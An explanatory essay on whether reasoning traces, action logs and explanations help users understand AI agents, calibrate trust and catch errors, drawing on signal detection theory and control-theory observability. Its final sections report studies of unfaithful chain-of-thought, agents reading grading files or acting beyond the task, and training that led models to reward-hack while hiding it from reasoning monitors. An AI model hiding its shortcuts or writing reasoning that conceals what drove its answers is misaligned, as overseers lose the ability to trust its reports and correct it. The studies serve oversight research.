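# Does making AI behaviour observable help users understand it, trust it rightly and catch its errors?

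## What users are shown, and how its effects are measured

Many AI systems now show users some of how they work. A chatbot displays the reasoning that came before its answer, a program that browses the web lists the pages it opened, and a recommendation comes with a few lines on why the system made it. Designers hope that people who see this will understand the system better, trust it about as far as it deserves, and notice when it has gone wrong. Observability is the extent to which people can work out a system's state and behaviour from its outputs. The term comes from control engineering, where it has an exact mathematical definition. No single study seems to have tested whether the observability of a whole system brings all three benefits, so the evidence comes from studies of the parts.

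Suppose a person asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, to buy museum tickets for Saturday, and a few minutes later the agent reports success. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which the agent might select tickets for the wrong day or the museum might be closed on the day the user wanted. The user could fix either problem by taking over the browser or refusing to approve the payment, but first has to notice it. The user sees a plan, a list of clicks and page visits with a short reason for each, some screenshots and a closing summary. All of this may be accurate and still not reveal the error, because if the agent never looked up the opening hours, the user would have to notice that a step is missing from the list.

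### Three kinds of display

A display is whatever the interface shows about how a system works or what it did, such as a reasoning trace, an action log or an explanation.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher says that traces "really are just text", which the model has learned to write into a scratchpad, and that they can be long and confusing.

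Few users read a raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation current in November 2026, no setting returns one from a Claude model. Developers instead receive a summary written by a different model, and with the newest models they must ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its GPT models and supplies a summary only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the summary is the only part of the thinking that leaves the system. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since whoever runs them can read everything they write. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers of chat applications to show users a summary, because the raw text may contain harmful content or instructions that the developer did not mean users to see.

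This matters when interpreting experiments, because a participant who studies a raw trace from an open model sees something that most users of commercial products never see. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) uses "reasoning trace" for what the model writes and "reasoning representation" for the form in which a user sees it.

An action log is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, such as the pages it opened, the commands it ran and the files it changed. Magentic-UI, the research interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues study, is a fairly full example. It shows the plan and then a description of each action, and users can collapse a group of actions into a summary. A live view of the browser appears alongside. The interface also stores this view as screenshots, and an icon next to an action takes the user to the matching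 one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call all of this a "trace", which can be confused with a reasoning trace. Commercial products also mix reasoning with actions. Users of ChatGPT Agent can switch between an activity view, which combines the two, and a view of the agent's desktop, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of agents.

Because the log mixes actions with reasons, readers can easily miss that screenshots can confirm only the actions. A screenshot can show whether the entry "Opened the museum's ticket page" is true, but it can't show whether the reason given in "Chose the official site because it is more reliable" is the real one.

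An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, often written after the fact. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers, separates explanations of a specific output (this plant is probably poison oak because of such-and-such features) from general ones about the whole system (the app identifies plants by colour and leaf shape). An explanation may also come from a different system than the one that produced the output, and a reader would find it hard to tell. For one experimental condition in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took answers from one model, DeepSeek R1, and had another, DeepSeek V3, write arguments for them. The reasoning summaries in commercial products are somewhere between a trace and an explanation, because they are one model's account of another model's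 text. Faithfulness is how well any of these accounts matches what in fact produced the output, and it has its own tests and evidence.

### From display to discovered error

The hope, as Google PAIR describes it, is that explanations give users a clear mental model of what the system can and cannot do, so they know when to trust its output and when to apply their own judgement. For this to work, users must pay attention to the display, understand it, develop calibrated trust (trust that matches how reliable the system is), and then find the error. The museum tickets example shows how each step can fail.

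Users may never look at what they are shown, because agents are slow and people delegate errands so that they can do something else meanwhile. OpenAI apparently considers this a current problem. According to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites to make sure that the user is watching. Users who do pay attention may still not understand what happened. Someone can read forty entries of clicking and scrolling without realizing that the site's calendar opened on the wrong weekend and the agent didn't change it.

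A user who follows the log may still be persuaded by a sensible-looking process that the result is sound, and so trust the agent more when they should trust it less. Even well-judged trust may not help them catch a particular error. A user may know that the agent gets one booking in ten wrong and not notice that this is one of them. Product instructions tend to leave that check to the user. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ends its list of steps by telling people to review the result and its source before relying on it.

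The user can also bypass this whole chain by opening the confirmation email and reading "Sunday", without any display of the agent's conduct. When participants in a study can check the outcome this way, it is hard to tell what the display contributed, so Palod and colleagues ruled it out. Their participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem themselves. This isolates the effect of the display, but it also removes what may be its best use, which is giving users something they can check against another source. Lim and colleagues build on earlier work which holds that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. A user who can check one line of a log against a museum's website is in quite a different position from someone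 who has only the log, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

### Understanding, trust and error detection as measurements

Researchers measure understanding in two ways, which can give different results. They can ask people how well they understand the system, which measures perceived understanding, or they can test that understanding, for example by showing people a new case and asking what the system will do with it. The museum user who says "I see how it works" scores well on the first measure but may be unable to predict what the agent will do when Saturday is sold out. Lim and colleagues use a narrower test, of what they call structural understanding. Participants read a displayed chain of reasoning and identify its key step, the point where the approach shifts, or the step that supports another. These questions have right and wrong answers, but they test only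 whether participants understand the text on the screen. Someone could do well on them without knowing how the model would behave next time.

Trust is harder to measure, because the word covers both a state of mind and a choice. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, whose definition of trust AI researchers still use, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since people who think they can do the job better by hand tend to do so.

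A questionnaire score and a record of which answers people accepted measure different things and can give conflicting results. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Some questionnaires also put "Do you trust ChatGPT?" next to items on whether ChatGPT is reliable, which mixes people's attitude towards the system with their estimate of how reliable it is. Surveys that relate explanation to trust have the same ambiguity.

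Whichever measure is used, a higher score is not in itself a success. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. More trust would have helped in the mills but not on the ship, so they advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

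For a single decision, appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong output. Rejecting correct output is a form of what Lee and See call disuse.

Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity, a distinction that is often missing from discussions of "calibrated trust". Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely their trust follows differences in that capability, and specificity is whether it attaches to a particular function or moment. A user who puts 90 per cent trust in an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has perfect overall calibration, but if they trust every booking equally, good or bad, that trust will not help them catch errors.

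A test of error detection needs clean cases as well as planted errors, because somebody who calls everything wrong would find every error. The clean cases let it record false alarms (errors reported where there are none) alongside hits. It should also ask people to point to the faulty step. Such a test takes a lot of work to build. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve 140 problems in six formats, from a bare answer to elaborate plans, and kept the 27 problems on which all six formats led to the right answer. For nine of these, they inserted one mistake per text, which produced 42 flawed texts with a known error in a known place. Participants located the error and then chose its type from a list of five. Only two of the types, a wrong calculation and a wrong premise, ever occurred. The other three were included to identify participants who sensed that something was wrong but didn't know what.

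Planting errors makes the scoring exact but the test somewhat less realistic, because a model's own mistakes may come several at a time or span more than one line. "Missing reasoning step" was also one of the options that were never correct, although a missing step was the mistake when nobody checked the museum's opening hours.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

Signal detection theory converts hits and false alarms into two more useful measures. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias is the person's general tendency to accept or reject outputs, regardless of their quality.

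Sensitivity and response bias can be defined with a model in which each answer seems right to the user to some degree. Correct answers seem more right on average, but the degree varies, so correct and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The user accepts every answer above some cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias is where the user sets the cutoff.

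Now let two users, Dana and Omar, each judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 100) | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 50 | 10 |
| Correct judgements (of 200) | 90 + 50 = 140 | 50 + 90 = 140 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| z of acceptance rate, right answers | 1.28 | 0 |
| z of acceptance rate, wrong answers | 0 | −1.28 |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 |

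To compute d′, one turns each acceptance rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. Half the area lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0. Nine tenths lie below 1.28, so z(0.90) = 1.28, and by symmetry z(0.10) = −1.28. Then

d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers).

A person who accepts both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, meaning they can't tell them apart. Counting reported errors instead of acceptances gives the same d′, because z(1 − p) = −z(p).

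Dana and Omar are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but Dana leans towards yes and Omar towards no. If one person judged like Omar before a display appeared and like Dana afterwards, their acceptance of right answers would rise by 40 points and their overreliance would rise from 10 per cent to 50. Their score on a trust questionnaire might well rise too, but they would be no better at telling good answers from bad.

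Whether it is better to lean towards accepting or rejecting answers depends on how often the system is right and how much harm its mistakes do. If the system is right nine times in ten, then out of 1,000 answers Dana judges 860 correctly and Omar only 540, because he rejects many right ones. He also accepts fewer wrong answers, 10 compared with her 50. Dana's habits seem preferable for questions about museum tickets, but Omar's look better for drug doses, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

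Some measures can be mistaken for sensitivity. Palod and colleagues, for example, define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that the user judged correct. In the table, this is 50 out of 140 for Dana, or 36 per cent, and 10 out of 60 for Omar, or 17 per cent. Omar appears twice as discerning, but he is only less willing to accept answers. False trust also depends on how often the system is right. When nine answers in ten are right, Dana's falls to about 6 per cent, although her judgement has not changed. Palod and colleagues point out that someone who rejected nearly everything would do best on this score, and they also report accuracy.

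Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight answers, four right and four wrong. One group read the model's raw reasoning trace and another read arguments both for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4 per cent of the answers correctly. The trace readers accepted 76 per cent of the right answers and, as the accuracy figure implies, about 55 per cent of the wrong ones. Readers of the two-sided arguments accepted 68 and 47 per cent. Palod and colleagues prefer the two-sided arguments because their readers accepted fewer wrong answers. However, d′, which measures how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.58 for the trace and 0.54 for the arguments when calculated from these pooled rates, so the groups differed mostly in how readily they accepted any answer.

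## Whether observability belongs to the system or to the user

Engineers speak of observability, like reliability, as a property of the system alone. But when an AI agent fails to book museum tickets, a web developer may work out from its log exactly what went wrong, while the person who wanted the tickets learns nothing from it. If observability belongs to the agent, the ticket buyer has failed to use information that was available. If it depends on the reader, the agent is observable only to the developer, and researchers have to specify for whom they measured observability.

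### Kalman's test

The case that observability belongs to the system is clearest in control engineering. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which "intrinsic properties" of a machine or process matter for controlling it. He defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict its behaviour from then on. Its outputs are what can be measured directly, such as a car's speed. A quantity that depends on the state is observable if measuring the outputs for a finite time is enough to determine its exact value, whatever state the system started in. If every such quantity is observable, the system is completely observable.

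Kalman proved a test for linear systems, in which every number in the new state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. Lall, in *Observability and state estimation*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, writes such a system (without noise or outside inputs) as

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the list of n numbers that make up the state, and y is what the sensors show. The matrix A turns one state into the next, and C picks out what the sensors measure. The successive readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, and each supplies an equation about the same unknown starting state, x(0). Stacking C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix, O. The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, which means that it has n rows of which none is a sum of multiples of the others. Readings after the first n add no new equations, so if those n do not determine the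 state, watching for longer will not help.

For example, an object moving along a line at constant speed has a state made up of its position p and velocity v, so n is 2. Each second the position changes by v and the velocity stays the same, so the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1). An engineer can fit one sensor, to measure either position or velocity.

| | Position sensor | Velocity sensor |
|---|---|---|
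| C, the first row of O | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| CA, the second row of O | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Rank of O | 2 | 1 |
| Readings, starting at 3 m and moving at 2 m/s | 3, 5, 7, … | 2, 2, 2, … |
| Readings, starting at 300 m and moving at 2 m/s | 300, 302, 304, … | 2, 2, 2, … |

Two readings from the position sensor are enough to recover the state. The object began at 3 metres, and its velocity is 5 − 3 = 2 metres per second, although no instrument measured velocity. The velocity sensor gives the same readings whether the object began at 3 metres or at 300, so, as Lall shows, no processing can recover the state.

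The US Air Force Academy's teaching demonstration *6-State Kalman Filter* uses a larger version of the example, with position, velocity and acceleration in two dimensions. When a student turns off the position sensor and leaves the velocity sensor on, the estimated position drifts and its margin of error grows without limit. The course text attributes this to the structure of the motion, not to the estimation program.

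This is a strong argument that observability belongs to the system, because a better engineer or a faster computer would do no better with the velocity readings. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) shows that observability also doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the state. In one of its examples, an engineer measures the current in a circuit with a coil and a matched capacitor. The current depends only on the difference between the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, so nobody can work out their sum from it, however long they measure.

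However, "the system" has to include the sensors. The moving object was the same in both columns of the table, and only the instrument differed. By analogy, whether an AI agent is observable depends on what it records.

Software engineers adopted the word for programs whose parts run on many computers. *The Kieker Observability Framework Version 2* (Yang, Reichelt and colleagues, 2025) defines observability as how well one can infer a program's internal state from its monitoring data, and calls it a fundamental property of software that engineers should consider at the design stage. The data are of three kinds. Metrics are numbers sampled at regular intervals, such as processor use or error rates. Logs are text records of separate events. Traces follow a single request through the parts of the system and are unrelated to a language model's reasoning traces. The definition is close to Kalman's,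 but it has no rank test, because nobody has the matrices A and C for a system such as an online shop.

### What the observer already knows

Kalman's result describes what an observer can work out from the readings, given the system's equations and the ability to solve them. Lall lists A and C among the things known from the start. Kalman's estimating scheme contains an exact copy of the system's dynamics. It uses the copy to predict the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and uses the difference to correct its estimate. Kalman noted that the calculation has one whole interval between measurements in which to finish.

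An observer who doesn't know the equations can infer less from the readings. Someone who knows that the object moves at constant speed can infer from readings of 3 and 5 metres, taken one second apart, that its velocity is 2 metres per second. But an object that starts at 1 metre per second and gains 2 metres per second every second also gets from 3 metres to 5 in the first second. A third reading would distinguish the two, since the steady object would be at 7 metres and the accelerating one at 9, but this helps only an observer who has thought of acceleration.

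The USAFA demonstration lets students make a related mistake on purpose. Without changing the object or the sensor, they can set the estimating program to treat the motion as smoother than it is. This makes the program an overconfident observer. It reports a narrower margin of error, and the true error exceeds that margin.

Extra knowledge can also make up for a poor sensor. A person who saw the object leave the 3-metre mark can work out its later positions from velocity readings alone. Kalman excludes such knowledge by requiring the readings to be sufficient from any starting state. That rule makes sense for a theory of control, but people who use AI agents often know something about where a task began.

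In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) contrast ordinary software, whose program logic largely determines its behaviour, with agents, which depend on a probabilistic model, tools, memory and many steps of reasoning. They argue that the usual methods of searching logs for abnormal patterns are inadequate for failures peculiar to agents, such as faulty plans for dividing up a task. For example, a coding agent can finish a program that contains bugs even though nothing abnormal happened while it was building it.

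The company that runs a model has the equations in one sense, since it can compute every number in the network and run an exact copy. But running the copy doesn't show whether the agent checked the museum's opening hours. Someone has to translate the numbers into facts about the errand, and Kalman's theorem doesn't provide that translation. An engineer using the theorem wants to know the system's whole state, whereas the person buying the ticket wants three or four facts about what happened.

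### Observability as the user's work

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, put this interpretation at the centre. For David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who studied pilots and cockpit automation, observability concerns the cognitive work of extracting meaning from data, which they distinguish from the data merely being available. A number somewhere on a cockpit screen is available, but it is little help to a pilot who has no reason to look at it just then.

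Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, hold that users need to see what automated agents are doing and will do next, in relation to the state of the process. They pair observability with directability, the user's ability to redirect the machine when they see a need to intervene. For example, seeing that an agent is about to pay for the wrong day is most useful to someone who can still stop the payment.

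In *What Is Observability?*, a 2022 O'Reilly book chapter, the software engineers Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda also argue that observability concerns how people interact with complex systems and try to understand them. They reject the idea that metrics, logs and traces add up to observability. Their test is whether a team can explain any state the software gets into, however strange, without writing new code to investigate it. If the 142nd slowest user complains, for example, the team should be able to find out why that person's requests are slow. The writers want the answer within seconds, so that the investigator can ask the next question without losing track of the problem.

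Writers have not settled on whether observability belongs to the system or to the user. *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda, 2026) calls it "a property of software dependability", as fundamental as reliability or availability. An article on the trade site LeadDev combines both ideas, describing observability as a property of some systems that makes extracting meaning easier.

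Practical guidance for developers also defines observability in relation to the person observing the system. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* says observability lets people ask questions about a system "without knowing its inner workings", which is nearly the reverse of Kalman's condition. The primer considers an application properly instrumented when its developers already have all the information they need to troubleshoot a problem, so the standard depends on what the developers need. Surfing Complexity's *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023) argues more generally that every observability tool has built into it a model of the system and a model of how its operator thinks and perceives.

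The philosopher Paul Humphreys reached a similar position by studying computer simulations. *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) defines epistemic opacity relative to a person and a time, so it makes no sense to call a process opaque without saying to whom. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know every part of it that bears on what they are entitled to believe about the result. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know all those parts. A climate simulation may be essentially opaque to every human being because it involves more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime.

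Tomsett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that whether a machine-learning system is interpretable depends on a person's role. They distinguish, among others, those who build a system, those who operate it, those affected by its decisions, and those who audit it. An auditor may need to know how the agent generally chooses among ticket sellers, while the buyer needs to know about a specific seller on a particular Saturday.

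### Four difficult logs

Suppose the museum agent writes a complete and accurate log in Finnish, which its user cannot read. The agent is perfectly observable if observability belongs to the system, but not observable to this user at all if observability is the work of extracting meaning. A translation would solve the problem without any change to the agent, which suggests that the agent's record was never at fault. But translation works here only because the log contains the facts. The velocity readings did not contain the object's position, so no translator could have found it there. An account that considers only the user does not distinguish this failure, which requires a new sensor, from one that a translation would fix.

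Suppose a web developer and a novice read the same agent log, written in English. It has entries for opening the ticket page, selecting two adults and paying, but none for choosing a date. The developer knows that booking calendars often open on today's date, and suspects that the agent has bought tickets for today. The novice sees an orderly purchase. The developer's rough model of how such sites behave serves the same purpose as Kalman's equations. Researchers have compared experts and novices on agents' real logs, but the conceptual point doesn't depend on their results.

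Someone who thinks that observability belongs to the system could reply that the missing date was recoverable and the novice just failed to recover it. That reply is convincing for the moving object, because everybody accepts the same equations of motion. For a booking site, "recoverable" has no meaning until we say how much background knowledge the reader may use, and choosing the web developer's knowledge as the standard makes the definition depend on a reader.

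A log that is easy to read but false causes more trouble for the view that observability belongs to the user. The entry "Checked opening hours: open on Saturday" is easy to understand even if the agent never checked. A definition based on ease of interpretation would then make the log highly observable, which can't be right. Christoffersen and Woods avoid this problem by requiring users to see what the agent is doing, because users can't see an agent do something it didn't do.

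Kalman's observer knows C, meaning how the readings depend on the state, and the false log destroys that knowledge. Suppose that the position sensor reads 10 metres too high, so the readings are 13 and 15. An observer who trusts the sensor gets the position wrong by 10 metres but still gets the correct velocity, 2. An observer who suspects the sensor can treat its error as a third unknown, b, that stays constant. The state is now (p, v, b) and the sensor measures p + b, so the three rows of O are (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The middle row is the average of the other two, so the rank is 2 when it needs to be 3. The readings determine the velocity and the sum p + b, but not p itself. More readings from the same sensor cannot remove this doubt, though a second, independent sensor could.

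*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an AI agent in an isolated environment and records its activity from outside, at the boundary with the operating system. It captures every program started, file accessed and computer contacted. By contrast, an agent's own log holds only what the agent reports. When the agent runs a helper script, the log records the command but not the files the script reads or the computers it contacts, so a script could upload a user's private keys and appear in the log as a single harmless line.

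Bühler and colleagues ran agents three times on each of 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the usual tests of the result, the agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18 per cent and had read the files used for grading in 7 per cent. Recording system calls revealed behaviour that those tests had missed, but it did not make the agent observable to everyone, since few ordinary users, such as people buying tickets, could interpret a list of system calls. Bühler and colleagues condense each run into a diagram of commands, files and hosts, and leave developers to interpret the resulting scores.

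Even a true and readable log may be too long to read in time. If an agent adds an entry every three seconds and a careful reader needs five seconds for each, then after 300 entries the agent has been working for 15 minutes and the reader is ten minutes behind. The agent may have paid for something before the reader catches up. The same log would be adequate the next morning for someone who wanted to ask for a refund. Humphreys' definition easily covers both cases, since the purchase was opaque to the user at the moment of payment but not once they had read the log the next day. The problem doesn't arise for Kalman's observer, because its calculations are always finished before the next measurement.

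Waiting also helps, because more readings usually give better evidence. When sensors are noisy, Lall measures a state's observability by the uncertainty left in the best estimate. For the object at constant speed, with one position reading per second and independent errors, the variance of the estimated velocity after t readings is 12/(t(t² − 1)) times the variance of a single reading. If a single reading has a standard error of 1 metre, the standard error of the velocity is about 1.4 metres per second after two readings and 0.11 after ten. The rank is 2 in both cases, so the yes-or-no test gives the same result, even though the difference could matter a great deal to someone who has to act.

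### Who, for what task and in what time

A claim about how observable an agent is needs to specify the system, the display, the observer, the task and the time available. For example, the claim might be that adults without technical training can tell from a particular agent's log, within two minutes, whether it checked the opening hours. This could be true even if they couldn't tell whether it checked prices, and it might be false if they had only ten seconds.

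On this relational account, Kalman's theorem remains true and sets an important limit. If an observer who knows the equations and makes no mistakes cannot recover a fact from the readings, nobody can recover it from those readings alone. When such an observer could recover the fact, much still depends on the people reading them and what they are trying to do.

Regulators may find it hard to work with a definition of observability that depends on the user. A rule that agents must be observable would not set a definite standard, because the same agent would comply for some customers and not for others. A supplier could blame every failure on the user, and a buyer could not compare two agents that different people had tested. An agent could also become less observable with no change to its code, because its new customers were less experienced.

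But many regulated properties are relational in the same way. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and, in ordinary amounts, harmless to people, so the same chocolate can become a danger when a household gets a dog. This doesn't make toxicity subjective or rule out a warning label, which only needs to state the species and the dose.

A rule could likewise define the system's part in observability as what a specified group of observers could find out by specified means. It might have two clauses. One would list what the record must contain, such as every site the agent contacted and every payment it made, and specialists could check this without recruiting users. The other would require that people from a specified group can answer certain questions about a run within a set time, using only the display. Suppliers would then know what to build, and buyers could compare agents on the same terms.

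Designers of military and other government systems already have a procedure for writing requirements of this kind. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, call an automated system observable when it gives its human partner "the needed level of insight" into the sources and calculations behind its recommendations. The guide, published by the research organization MITRE, explains how to specify what is needed. Designers start with general requirements from the research literature, which cover how reliable the system is, what it is doing and what it intends to do. They then interview experienced people about their work, at least three to five for each role, and adapt the requirements to that work. The resulting requirements are based on the needs of particular people, but they are as definite as other engineering requirements.

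Somebody still has to choose the class of observers, and suppliers have an interest in choosing a capable one. Even if a system passes for the group, a member who reads more slowly than the others may not be able to observe it. The "stated means" also need careful definition, because a user might give the log to another language model and ask what happened. That could make a very long log usable, but Bühler and colleagues warn that such models may miss details and that hostile text in an agent's records can mislead them. An agent that is observable with a second model's help may not be observable without it, so a rule or an experiment should specify whether observers have that help. These are ordinary difficulties in setting a standard, and they do not make observability impossible to specify.

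### What a study should measure

If observability belongs wholly to the system, researchers have little need for typical users to measure it. They could give skilled analysts the log and full documentation and count how many facts about the run the analysts recover, or they could compare the log with an independent record. These tests would expose missing and false entries, but an agent could pass them with a log that no customer understands.

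If observability is instead something the user does, a study has to give people a task and record their accuracy, time and effort. By itself, such a study can't show whether poor answers come from a bad log or from inexperienced readers. Under the relational account, researchers need to vary both the log and the readers. They can give one log to several kinds of reader, and several logs to comparable groups of readers, keeping the task and time limit the same. They can then see whether a change to the display helps everyone or only experts.

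Many surveys ask users to rate how transparent or understandable a system is. If 200 people use the same agent with the same display and rate its observability from 1 to 7, the differences in their ratings must come from the people and their circumstances, such as their experience, patience, choice of errands or liking for new technology. Even if those who give higher ratings also trust the agent more, this cannot show that more observable agents earn more trust, because the study included only one agent.

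Averaging many users' ratings for each of several agents would come closer to measuring the agents themselves, since individual differences would partly cancel out. An agent with a fluent but false log could still get an excellent average, because ratings measure only perceived understanding. To learn about the agent itself, a researcher has to vary the agent or its display across comparable groups of users, ask them questions, and check their answers against what the agent did.

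## Whether the display is a true record

Researchers can test a display's accuracy without users by comparing the display with independent evidence of what the system did. That accuracy limits what any user can learn from the display, because even an expert reading a reasoning trace closely cannot detect an influence that left no sign in it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a trace by deliberately influencing the model and checking whether the trace mentions the influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, attributes the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

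In Young's version, a model first answers a multiple-choice question with no hint. Suppose it chooses B, the right answer. The researcher then asks again and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model chooses D, the hint has presumably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the model acknowledges the hint's influence in its trace. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which it does. Answers that stay the same don't count, since the hint may have had no effect on them.

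In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more often but mentioned them in under 2 per cent of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, the newest from early 2026, using 498 questions. The five hints that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

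DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39 per cent in the earlier study to 74.8 per cent in the newer one. To explain the rise, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the newer scoring counted more things as an acknowledgement. The scoring does matter. Young scored the same traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched for phrases such as "professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

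| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags on the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

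The large gap for the professor probably comes from traces that include the professor's view but then give other reasons for choosing D. A reader of such a trace would learn that the hint was there but not that it determined the answer.

Phrase searches can also miss acknowledgements. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses one to find traces that reveal hidden instructions. On 120 labelled traces, the search produced no false positives but found only 72.3 per cent of the disclosures. If a model disclosed its instructions 70 per cent of the time, the search would therefore put the rate at only about 50 per cent.

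Some answers also change by chance, and a trace is not unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect. When Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, the model switched to that answer in about 3 per cent of runs, so chance can explain few of the changes overall. It may explain a larger share for the hint about an earlier conversation, where only 11 per cent of answers changed, and this could be one reason for that hint's low rate.

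The hint test is better at finding unfaithful traces than at confirming faithful ones, because a trace that mentions one planted hint may still omit other influences. Young also describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need that half to produce it. Answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

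An incomplete trace can still be very informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning to look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. This could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. Developers risk losing this advantage if they train models to produce reasoning that looks good, which is the danger that "obfuscation" in the title refers to.

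### When training penalizes the reasoning

During training, a model's attempts receive scores, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. Suppose that an honest attempt at a programming task scores 60 points on average, while a shortcut that fools the tests scores 100. A developer who dislikes shortcuts subtracts 50 points whenever the model mentions one in its reasoning. A shortcut it mentions now scores 50, less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still scores 100. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut would score 100, so the scores would not discourage the model from mentioning them.

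Google accidentally applied this kind of pressure in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, including Argon. During the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. These details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

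If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the decline, which seems reasonable, though it is based on only one other run.

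Developers may also make a model's reasoning misleading without penalizing mentions of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training a model with a common penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, possibly because the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning and the penalty discouraged anything else.

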